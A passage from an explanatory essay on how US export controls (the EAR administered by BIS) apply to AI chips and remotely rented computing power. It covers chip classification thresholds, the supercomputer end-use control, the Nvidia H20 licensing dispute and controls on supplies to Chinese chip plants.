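# US end-use and US-person export controls and remote access to AI chips

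## What US export controls attach to, and why renting computing power mostly escapes them

US export controls are rules on which goods, software and technology may leave the United States, who may receive them abroad and for what purposes. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. To send a controlled item to a restricted destination, a company must apply for a license, which BIS may refuse. Since October 2022 the EAR have restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models.

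A company can use such chips without owning any. Cloud providers rent out computing power over the internet. The customer sends software and data to a data center, which runs the software and returns the results. If the provider supplies only processing, storage or networking and the customer runs its own software, the arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Until November 2026 the EAR restricted little of this trade, and only through controls that BIS had written for other activities. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) observed that countries such as China could not receive shipments of the chips but could generally still use them remotely, in the United States or in other countries that needed no license to receive them. BIS (2026) then issued a rule on remote access through data centers in third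 countries.

### Items, uses and people

A control in the EAR can attach to an item that moves, to its intended use or user, or to the conduct of a US person.

Item controls apply to commodities, software and technology (roughly, technical know-how). Under part 734 of the regulations, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the items over which BIS claims jurisdiction include everything in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign goods made with US technology. Whether an item "subject to the EAR" needs a license depends on its classification on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items, and on where it is going, to whom and for what use.

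An end-use control applies because of what someone will do with an item, even if that type of item would not otherwise need a license. A seller may be able to send a replacement pump to most factories in China without a license, but needs one if it knows the pump will help make advanced chips there. End-user controls work the same way for particular recipients, such as the organizations on BIS's Entity List. Both kinds of control apply only when someone ships or hands over an item.

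A US-person control restricts what certain people and companies do, including the services they perform, even when no item is involved. According to Covington (2022), a law firm's guide to the first chip rule, US persons include US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live or work, certain refugees and other protected individuals, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone present in the United States. A separately established foreign subsidiary of a US company is not a US person, though its American employees are.

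Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to cloud computing in 2023. They concluded that only US-person controls could govern a cloud service, because item, end-use and end-user controls apply only to goods, software and technology. This seems right about the service itself, but it leaves out the earlier supply of chips to the data center. An end-use control can make that supply depend on whom the data center will serve, and BIS used one this way in November 2026.

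### Export, reexport, transfer and knowledge

Item and end-use controls apply when certain events occur, and BIS defines those events. An export is mainly "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a "deemed export". A reexport occurs when someone sends an item that is subject to the EAR between two foreign countries. A company that sends a server from Texas to Singapore exports it, and a buyer who then sends it on to Shanghai reexports it.

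An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, even if the item does not move. For example, a Singapore company makes an in-country transfer if it sells its servers to another company in Singapore and leaves them in their racks.

Of these definitions, in-country transfer comes closest to describing a rental. Read literally, it might cover a foreign data center that takes on a new customer, since the chips then have a new user. BIS does not appear to have read it that way before November 2026. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing do not discuss the point. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, states that US export controls previously did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required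 a license.

Many of the controls also depend on what a company knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that a fact exists or will occur. A chip seller who has never seen a buyer's customer list may still have knowledge if the other signs are strong enough. The standard has had less effect on cloud providers. As CSET pointed out, providers had no duty to record where their customers were or which chips those customers could use, and the due diligence that BIS expects of exporters did not extend to services.

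BIS can settle such doubts by telling a company that it needs a license, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" notice. BIS may notify one company individually or notify everyone by amending the EAR. In the provisions on foreign-made items, only two senior officials can give or direct an individual notice, and a written version must follow any oral notice within two working days. A company that has heard nothing from BIS must still comply with the other requirements.

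In October 2022, BIS published a notice telling US persons that certain help to Chinese chipmaking required a license. BIS (2022) explained that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry made it hard to tell what an item was for, which weakened controls that depended on a US person's knowledge of a weapons use. The notice therefore applied even when the US person could not determine the precise end use.

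### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS released its first chip rule on 7 October 2022 and phased it in over two weeks. Controls on chipmaking equipment and on supplies to advanced chip plants in China took effect that day, and the notice to US persons followed on 12 October. Controls on AI chips, and on items for supercomputers in China, began on 21 October. From then on a company needed a license to send the chips to China or to transfer them within it, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Its stated reasons were China's use of advanced computing in military planning, surveillance and the design of weapons, including nuclear weapons.

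The second rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. BIS changed the definition of a controlled chip and expanded the license requirement to cover three of the EAR's lists of countries (Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5), except countries also in Groups A:5 or A:6. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau, and adopted a presumption of approval for the other destinations unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

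Two entries on the Commerce Control List do most of the work of identifying AI chips. Entry 3A090 covers the chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them, so that a company cannot avoid the control by shipping the chips inside a server. In 2022 the definition of 3A090 turned partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped that test in 2023 and relied on computing power instead, which it measures as total processing performance (TPP):

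TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

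BIS gives the example of a chip with an advertised speed of 300 trillion floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Half of 300 is 150 MacTOPS, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP (2 × 300 × 8). If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. If a chip can run faster by skipping zeros in the data, the manufacturer must use its speed without that shortcut.

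A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry. Below 4,800, classification also depends on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more. The less strict 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

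A chip's area can therefore determine its classification. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under 3A090.a if its area is 300 square millimeters (a density of about 6.7), under 3A090.b if it is 500 square millimeters (a density of 4), and outside 3A090 if it is 800 square millimeters (a density of 2.5). Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers are also outside 3A090 unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

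Many of these chips are made outside the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, under which an item made abroad can be subject to the EAR because of the US technology used to make it. For advanced chips, the rule has a product test and a destination test. To meet the product test, the chip must match 3A090 or a related entry. It must also be the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or come from a plant with essential equipment that is the product of specified US technology or software. Testing machines count as essential equipment.

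The destination test depends on knowledge of where the chip is going. In October 2022 the covered destination was China. BIS extended the test to its longer list of countries in November 2023, and by April 2026 the text covered any location worldwide. So a chip made in Taiwan on American machines and shipped straight to Shanghai needs a BIS license, although it never enters the United States. Under the earlier versions, the same chip could be subject to the EAR when shipped to one country but not when shipped to another.

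### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

BIS explained how it treats rented computing power in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions. In the first, BIS (2009) wrote that the service of providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any item to the user. Sending the user controlled software or unpublished technical instructions is still an export.

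In the same letter, BIS wrote that cloud services, though otherwise outside the EAR, are subject to a restriction on US persons. A US person needs a license to perform any service that the person knows will directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A cloud provider needs this license only if it has knowledge in the defined sense.

According to Latham & Watkins, BIS added in January 2011 that a provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, so it needs no deemed-export license for foreign IT staff who can see that data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) reaffirmed the 2009 position and applied it to software, so a customer who runs a program in the cloud without downloading it has not received an export of that program. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists all three letters.

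Latham & Watkins call the letters fact-specific, and note that BIS was addressing providers' duties and did not intend the letters as a complete set of rules. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. It was considering a provider that could not see what application the customer was running. A provider that helps a customer plan a large cluster for training an AI model may know much more about the customer's use, which is particularly relevant to the weapons caveat.

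A less noticed part of the 2009 letter concerns computers that had gone abroad under a license exception (a standing permission to ship without a license). A condition of the exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or remotely. BIS held that this condition would still apply if the owner used the machine to provide a cloud service, but waived it where customers drew on many machines at once and no one could tell which ones they were using. BIS therefore accepted as early as 2009 that conditions on the shipment of a computer could govern its later remote use.

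Sources disagree about whether the gap was in the statute or only in BIS's regulations. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has said that BIS had no authority to require a license for remote use of advanced chips. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS that authority. CSET wrote in 2023 that BIS could arguably already forbid US persons to sell such services to customers in China but had not done so. The two positions are partly compatible, because a control on US persons would not cover a foreign provider that kept Americans out of the sale.

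### Three rental arrangements

How US export controls apply to a customer in China that rents controlled chips depends largely on where the chips are. The chips are in China in arrangement A, in a third country in arrangement B, and in the United States in arrangement C.

In arrangement A, someone must first bring the chips into China, and an item control can attach to that export or reexport. It can attach again to an in-country transfer, when the chips pass to a new user or a new use inside China. Chips that arrived before October 2022 came in too early for the control on export or reexport, and CSET noted that data centers in China could go on using them. More chips may now arrive lawfully, because a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved license applications for some AI chips for China to case-by-case review. When the data center rents out its machines, nothing crosses a border,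 so a control can attach only to the conduct of a US person. That conduct can be hard to establish. The large American cloud companies work in China through local operating partners, as Chinese law requires, and the contracts may not make clear whether a US person is making the sale.

Arrangement B also begins with a shipment, here to the third country. Controls on it can depend on both the destination and the buyer, whose nationality can be decisive. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a license to receive these chips in any country. But if a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys the chips and rents time on them to a Chinese company, the buyer is Malaysian and the chips stay in Malaysia. The rental adds no export or reexport and, on BIS's apparent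 reading, no in-country transfer. The provider may also employ no US persons. That leaves the original shipment, and a control on it can cover the rental only if the seller knows about the rental in advance or BIS attaches lasting conditions. The rule of November 2026 is a control on the original shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as requiring a license for chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other D:5 countries.

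In arrangement C, the chips are subject to the EAR, like everything else in the United States, but no one exports them. CSET observed that even a Chinese cloud company's data center in Virginia could buy them without a license, because they would not leave the country. If the customer's results amount to controlled technology, sending them abroad is an export, but the provider is not responsible for it. BIS reasoned in a 2009 letter that the user gets the main benefit of that transmission, but that a user outside the country cannot be the "exporter", since the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. The letter therefore leaves no obvious exporter when the user is abroad, and CSET slightly oversimplifies it by saying that BIS treats the customer as the exporter.

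In arrangement C, the provider's own conduct is a better basis for control, since any company in the United States is a US person. But a US-person control would still apply only if the provider knew what it was supporting, and CSET thought a data center's employees were unlikely to know who was using the controlled chips.

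## The supercomputer end-use control

In its October 2022 rule, BIS also restricted the equipment that companies may supply for supercomputers in China. This end-use control is in section 744.23 of the EAR. BIS justified it by citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and state supercomputing centers, but it defined "supercomputer" by speed and physical size, regardless of owner or purpose. A commercial cloud company's cluster (a group of servers joined by a fast network) therefore qualifies if it is large and dense enough.

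### The provision as BIS issued it

BIS had earlier restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers by naming the organizations behind them. In 2015 it put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, along with supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to BIS, the university had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with US processors and boards, and the US government believed both were used in nuclear explosive activities. An Entity List entry affects only the organization it names, whereas section 744.23 has covered any supercomputer in China since 21 October 2022.

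A company needs a license under the provision if it exports, reexports or transfers an item on a short list, knowing that the item is for certain work on a supercomputer "located in or destined to" China. The list covers chips under six entries of the Commerce Control List, and computers, electronic assemblies and components under six entries, several of which are also among the entries for chips. One entry, 3A991, covers fairly ordinary electronics that companies could otherwise usually send to China without a license. BIS left out 3A090 and 4A090, the entries for AI chips and the computers containing them, which already needed a license for China. So the provision matters most for chips that fall below the AI-chip thresholds. The list does not include software or technology.

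This work includes developing, producing, installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing a supercomputer. The 2022 text also included "use", which in the EAR is a technical term for operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing taken together, rather than the ordinary sense of a customer running a program. BIS dropped the word from the version that took effect in November 2023.

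Under the provision's second branch, a company needs a license if it knows that its item will go into a component or a piece of equipment for a supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), replying to public comments, gave the example of a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer. BIS also wrote that stand-alone data storage equipment was not covered because it was not part of a computer, but in the next sentence it wrote that such equipment counted as a "component" for this purpose.

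Whether the provision applies depends on the exporter's knowledge at the time of shipment. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a machine below the threshold and quietly enlarge it later with other companies' equipment. BIS answered that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business and that it did not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China. A seller that saw no sign of a planned expansion would therefore not violate the provision if the buyer later enlarged the machine.

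No license exception is available, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In its introduction to the rule, BIS mentioned softer treatment for facilities in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. But the regulation itself gives this treatment only to chip plants, so an application to supply an American company's supercomputer in Shanghai would face the same presumption as one for a Chinese company's.

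BIS expected all of section 744.23, which also restricts supplies to chip plants, to produce five additional license applications a year. It expected 1,600 from the new item controls on advanced computing. The low figure may mean only that BIS thought sellers would not bother to apply. It is also consistent with BIS having had a few state-run supercomputers in mind rather than the cloud industry.

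BIS can also impose the license requirement by notice if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a supercomputer in China. It does not have to show that the seller knew anything, and the notice can cover any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the list.

### Foreign-made items

Plants outside the United States make many of the parts in a modern supercomputer. BIS therefore added a supercomputer foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(i), alongside the one for advanced chips. Like that rule, it has a product test based on the US technology, software or equipment used to make the item, but it sets no minimum performance. It also has an end-use test in place of a destination test. This test is met if someone knows that the item will be used in designing, building, running or servicing a supercomputer in China, or that it will go into a part for one.

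The end use of a processor can determine both whether BIS has jurisdiction over it and whether its sale needs a license. Suppose a plant in Taiwan uses American machines to make a mid-range processor, and a dealer ships it to Shenzhen. If the buyer is equipping an office, the processor may not be subject to the EAR. If the dealer knows it is for a supercomputer, the processor becomes subject to the EAR, and the dealer needs a license if the processor falls under one of the listed entries.

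BIS also extended its control over foreign-made items for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers. This control applies when one of these organizations is involved in a sale, whether or not its machine is large enough to meet the definition of a supercomputer.

### How many chips make a supercomputer

BIS defined a supercomputer as a computing "system" with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or at least 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second on numbers with fractional parts. Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers for their greater precision, while AI training can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

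The definition refers to theoretical capacity, so a machine's actual speed is irrelevant. The number of chips needed is the threshold divided by the peak speed of one chip. According to Nvidia's specifications, its A100 chip reaches 19.5 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) at ordinary 32-bit precision, and the version of its H100 for large servers reaches 67. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, reaches 44.

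| Chip | Ordinary 32-bit speed (teraflops) | Chips needed for 200 petaflops | TF32 speed (teraflops) | Chips needed for 200 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 10,257 | 156 | 1,283 |
| H100 | 67 | 2,986 | about 495 | 405 |
| H20 | 44 | 4,546 | 74 | 2,703 |

TF32 is a format in which Nvidia's chips store a number in 32 bits but use only 19 of them when multiplying. It is much faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a Washington policy group that argued against H20 sales, used TF32 speed to calculate the figure of 2,703 H20s. The definition does not mention TF32, and its wording, "single-precision (32-bit)" petaflops, seems to describe ordinary 32-bit arithmetic better. The choice between the two changes the number of H100s needed to meet the definition by a factor of seven.

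The 64-bit threshold is easier to meet with some chips. With their matrix units, the A100 reaches 19.5 teraflops at 64-bit precision and the H100 reaches 67, so 5,129 A100s or 1,493 H100s are enough to meet the threshold. The H20 has almost no 64-bit capacity.

These are modest numbers for an AI company. The Institute for Progress put the Colossus data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 200,000 chips in early 2025. In 2023 a commenter told BIS that the threshold was not difficult to reach. BIS defended the definition as clear, but in the same document it asked the public whether commercial data centers might increasingly fall under it. It also asked for criteria that would exclude purely commercial data centers but still cover supercomputers that support foreign government agencies. The definition had not changed when the Institute for Progress quoted it in April 2025.

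### The volume limit and the word "system"

The volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters) corresponds to 400 racks, each four feet wide, four feet deep and six and a half feet high, packed together without aisles and covering 6,400 square feet. BIS added that the volume may include empty floor space between racks, and adjacent floors if the system occupies more than one.

The Institute for Progress estimated that 2,703 H20s would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles a real data center needs, which is well inside the 41,600-cubic-foot limit. It assumed eight chips to a server, four servers to a rack, and two rows of racks with aisles around them. At the same spacing, 41,600 cubic feet would hold roughly 7,500 chips. That many H20s or H100s would easily exceed 200 petaflops at ordinary 32-bit precision. The same number of A100s would reach only about 146 petaflops,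 so an A100 cluster with this layout could qualify only through the 64-bit threshold, unless TF32 counts as 32-bit performance.

The definition doesn't make clear whether a cluster larger than 41,600 cubic feet qualifies. If the entire system had to fit in that volume, a hall with 20,000 chips would escape the control because of its size, which BIS can hardly have intended. It makes more sense to read the limit as a measure of density, so that a system qualifies if any 41,600 cubic feet of it contains 200 petaflops. The Institute for Progress seems to have read it this way.

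On that reading, an operator could stay outside the definition by spreading out its racks. With the layout above, an H20 cluster would stay below the threshold if about 40 percent of the rack positions were empty, or about 64 percent if TF32 speed counts. The operator would need a larger building and longer cables, but the cluster could have any number of chips.

Whether several data center halls count as one supercomputer depends largely on how far apart they are. Suppose two halls each contain 3,000 H20s and provide 132 petaflops at ordinary 32-bit precision. Neither hall is a supercomputer by itself. If a fast network joins them and both fit within 41,600 cubic feet, they could together form one 264-petaflop supercomputer. If they are at opposite ends of a large site, the volume enclosing both is too large.

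A commenter asked BIS what "closely coupled" computing cores meant in a note to the definition. BIS replied that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores working in parallel "in the same location", joined by a high-speed connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers that communicate over long distances through the internet do not meet the definition. BIS also called the note a general description that adds no requirements.

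None of this settles whether a hall that a provider divides among a hundred customers is one system. The EAR generally treat a system as a set of items designed or adapted to operate together for a specialized function. I expect a hall whose servers all share a fast network to qualify, because the provider could assign them all to a single customer the next day and the supercomputer definition counts theoretical capacity. A hall of servers on physically separate networks would be a harder case.

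### The changes of 2023

In January 2023 BIS added Macau to the October 2022 controls. In October 2023 it extended the supercomputer provision to every country in Group D:5, which includes Russia and Iran as well as China. The extension was narrower than the one for AI chips, which also covered Groups D:1 and D:4. The United Arab Emirates, for example, came under the item controls on AI chips, but section 744.23 still did not cover a supercomputer there. BIS described the supercomputer foreign direct product rule as also extending to D:5 and Macau.

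BIS rearranged the section at the same time through a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), so the supercomputer provision is now paragraph (a)(1). The 2023 license requirement for buyers headquartered in China is in paragraph (a)(3).

BIS also gave exporters two new "red flags", its term for warning signs that they must look into before making a sale. One is that the customer is known to develop or produce items for companies in D:5 countries that are involved with supercomputers. The other is that the customer intends to build a supercomputer. BIS told exporters to consider public information, the capability of the items, market data and the customer's statements about end use.

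BIS also clarified that the provision does not cover equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network if the equipment plays no part in the listed activities. Selling a supercomputer is not itself a listed activity, but a seller who knows that someone has broken or will break the rule in connection with the machine could commit a separate violation.

### Applying the control to rented computing power

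In arrangement A, where the chips are in China, the control can cover several kinds of supplier. Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai plans to rent out a dense cluster of 6,000 H20s, which has 264 petaflops at ordinary 32-bit precision. If the suppliers know of the plan, Nvidia needs a license to sell the chips, and a foreign server maker needs one to supply machines containing them. A Chinese distributor with H20s already in its warehouse also needs one, because handing them over is an in-country transfer. These requirements apply whoever the cloud company's customers are, even if all of them are game studios.

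The control also covers spare parts, including parts for machines that were in China before the rule. A commenter asked BIS to allow license exceptions for equipment that had arrived lawfully before 7 October 2022. BIS refused because parts and components are important to keeping such machines running, and it no longer supported the use of these items in China. The control can therefore degrade existing clusters by denying them replacement parts, as well as prevent new ones.

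The control's effect on repair work depends on where the work happens. According to BIS, sending an item to a repair company in the same country is an in-country transfer, since the repair company puts it to a different use. Sending it to another company for storage is also a transfer. If a technician comes to the owner's premises and the owner keeps possession and control, there is no transfer, so on-site labor without new parts is mostly outside section 744.23. A technician who knows that the chips arrived in violation of the EAR may still break a separate prohibition on servicing them.

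This answer is also relevant to whether a cloud rental is an in-country transfer. BIS looked at who has possession and control of the item. A cloud customer has neither, since the chips stay in the provider's racks and under its control. BIS's reasoning therefore supports the view that a new cloud customer does not by itself create a transfer, although BIS was not discussing rentals.

The rental of the Shanghai cluster therefore needs no license under the provision. The company sends its customer no listed items, and the software and data the customer uploads are not listed either. BIS had added a control on US persons who help with chipmaking, but no matching control for supercomputers.

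In arrangement B, with the chips in a third country, the control usually does not apply, because it depends on where the supercomputer is or where it is going. A cluster in Malaysia is not in China even if every customer is in Beijing. It is "destined to" China only if someone plans to move it there, so sending results to Beijing does not count. Given BIS's reply about computers that communicate over long distances through the internet, the customer's own computer in Beijing does not become part of the cluster. However, if the third country is itself in Group D:5, the location test is met wherever the customer is.

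The control does not cover arrangement C for the same reason. A supercomputer in Virginia is not in a D:5 country, even if its remote user is in China. When a commenter warned in 2023 that Chinese users could get around the control by renting computing power abroad, BIS shared the concern and wrote that it was still considering a regulatory response. It did not suggest that the existing provision already covered such rentals.

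### The H20 case

The most important dispute over the supercomputer control concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the AI-chip thresholds. The H20 performs up to 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold in entry 3A090. If its die has the same area as the H100's (814 square millimeters), its performance density is about 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 at which the entry covers chips with a lower TPP. The H20 instead falls under 3A991, one of the entries on the supercomputer list.

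Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a license unless it knew of a prohibited end use. In early April 2025, the news site The Information reported that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. The Institute for Progress argued that filling these orders would probably violate section 744.23. At about $12,000 a chip, the orders came to about 1.33 million H20s. To keep every cluster below 2,703 chips, the buyers would have had to build at least 494 clusters. Companies rarely build many small clusters when they can build a large one, because large models train better on many closely connected chips.

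Its other main evidence concerned Tencent's past conduct. A public code repository for Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, and training the model took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The Institute for Progress calculated that fewer than 2,703 H20s would have needed four to nine months to train it, depending on how efficiently Tencent used them. The institute thought a larger cluster was more likely, and noted that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months.

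It argued that the size of the orders was a red flag that obliged Nvidia to investigate. It urged BIS to send Nvidia a notice imposing a license requirement, or at least a letter setting out the red flags. The letter would not have stopped the sales, but Nvidia could no longer have claimed that it lacked knowledge.

The argument about order size is fairly strong. Even at ordinary 32-bit speed, where the limit rises to 4,545 chips per cluster, the buyers would have needed 294 clusters to stay within it. Nvidia could have been aware of a high probability that some chips would end up in a supercomputer without knowing which chips would go into which building. Rack spacing is a difficulty, however, because on the density reading a buyer could have kept a very large cluster below the threshold by spreading out the racks. The Institute for Progress assumed standard layouts and acknowledged that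 the definition leaves important details open, such as how much floor space to include.

The intended use also makes the case less certain. The Institute itself says the H20 is relatively slow at training but about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model). Small groups of chips working independently can serve many users, so a company doing inference has less need for one tightly connected machine. But inference had also become part of how companies develop models, for instance when a model generates data for its own further training. Inference servers could also meet the definition if a company put them in one dense hall for convenience.

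The evidence about Tencent is weaker. The instructions in the repository cover only fine-tuning, a later and usually much smaller stage of training. However, the Institute for Progress cited a separate analysis as confirming that Tencent used H20s. The estimate of training time also depends heavily on whether TF32 speed is the measure. A footnote in the same article gives a range of 67 to 151 days, which matches the calculation for about 4,546 chips, not 2,703. So if ordinary 32-bit speed is the right measure, Tencent could have trained the model without reaching the threshold in roughly two to five months, which would not have been unusually slow.

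The article's claim about DeepSeek has the same problem. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for China. If the H800 has the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed, the cluster had about 137 petaflops, which is below the 32-bit threshold. At TF32 speed, it had more than 1,000 petaflops. The cluster fell short of the 64-bit threshold because Nvidia had cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about one teraflop. Whether DeepSeek had a supercomputer under the rule therefore depends on whether TF32 speed counts toward the 32-bit threshold, which the definition does not address.

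Before these questions were settled, the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing on 15 April. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

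According to an editor's note from the Institute for Progress, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. In its filing, Nvidia said only that the license requirement addressed the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. This matches the standard for a notice under section 744.23, which requires no finding of a violation. The filing does not indicate that the government had found a violation by Nvidia or Tencent.

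Before the April 2025 notice, Nvidia needed a license to ship H20s to China only if it knew they were for a supercomputer. Afterwards it needed one for every H20 going there, even those in a single server for a small business. BIS had used an end-use provision to achieve nearly the same result as adding the chip to the control list, without amending the list or publishing a rule. The notice cut off cloud companies in China from new H20s, but it did not restrict renting out the roughly one million that the Institute for Progress estimated were already there.

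There was also a policy argument against the restriction. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that US chip controls had failed because they had spurred Chinese competitors. The Institute for Progress had argued that those competitors could not yet fill the gap. It put Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, at about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and thought Huawei might have enough stockpiled components to make only about a million 910Cs.

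The government soon changed course. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licenses, and in August the government issued licenses for sales to some customers in China. Officials expected the government to receive at least 15 percent of the revenue, but Nvidia reported in late August that no regulation had put this into effect. The presumption of denial in section 744.23 did not prevent the licenses because it is a policy for reviewing applications, not a ban.

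Few sales followed. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. By late August, Nvidia had shipped nothing under the new licenses, and it described its H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025 as insignificant.

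## The chipmaking control and the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers

Section 744.23 also restricts supplies to plants in China that make advanced chips. This control, in paragraph (a)(2), covers far more items than the supercomputer control. A company needs a license to send any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for developing or producing chips at a facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. This includes screws and tubing, as well as software and technology, which are not on the supercomputer list and which cloud companies sometimes send to customers.

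### Advanced-node chips and the plants that make them

BIS set a separate threshold for each main type of chip. In the version that took effect in November 2023, a logic chip, which performs calculations, was advanced-node if it had non-planar transistors or its maker used a process of 16/14 nanometers or less. For NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, the threshold was 128 layers of memory cells. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it was a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features on the chip) of 18 nanometers or less. BIS changed the DRAM measure in December 2024.

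One commenter saw no security reason to restrict supplies to NAND plants, since NAND memory is widely sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that it had set the threshold at 128 layers to separate widely available memory from the kinds that concerned it. Another commenter pointed out that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, because a chipmaker can use equipment intended for larger features to print smaller ones, for instance by patterning a wafer twice. BIS responded by tying the term to a chart in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document.

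The control depends on what a facility produces, so if a plant makes both advanced and older chips, supplies for its older production lines need a license too. BIS has explained in guidance to industry that the "facility" is the building where production at the restricted level takes place. This part of the control therefore doesn't seem to cover a chipmaker's design office in another building or a design company that owns no plant.

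"Production" in the EAR covers every stage of manufacture, including assembly and testing, so the control, read literally, would have covered work on finished chips that does not affect how advanced they are. In 2023 BIS excluded "back-end" steps such as assembly, testing and packaging, provided they do not alter the chip's technology level. A machine that screens finished chips for defects can qualify for the exclusion, but an instrument that monitors etching during fabrication cannot.

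Sellers often cannot tell what a Chinese plant makes. Under the supercomputer control, a seller that does not know the end use needs no license. The chipmaking control is stricter for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 of the Commerce Control List, which covers electronics. A seller needs a license if it knows that such an item is for developing or producing chips in China but does not know whether the chips are advanced-node. BIS applied this rule even to a distributor that knows some of its customers make older chips but cannot track all its products. The distributor needs a license for the whole supply unless it can identify the items that no one will use for chips.

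Several commenters asked BIS to publish a list of the plants it had in mind. BIS said it preferred to name organizations on the Entity List where it could, but sellers would still have to investigate companies it had not named. It accepted that some exporters would find the rule on unknown plants hard to follow, and said the rule would have less effect on Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities.

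In 2023, BIS also extended the control from China and Macau to all of Group D:5. It replaced the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for license applications where a foreign-made product outside the EAR could do the same job.

### A chipmaker that rents computing power and design software

Suppose a Chinese company makes 7-nanometer logic chips at a plant in Shanghai. Its engineers at the plant want to simulate a new etching process and lay out a new chip. The company rents servers from a provider in Singapore and subscribes to American design software. The EAR's definition of "development" covers all stages before serial production, including design research and layouts, so both projects count as developing chips.

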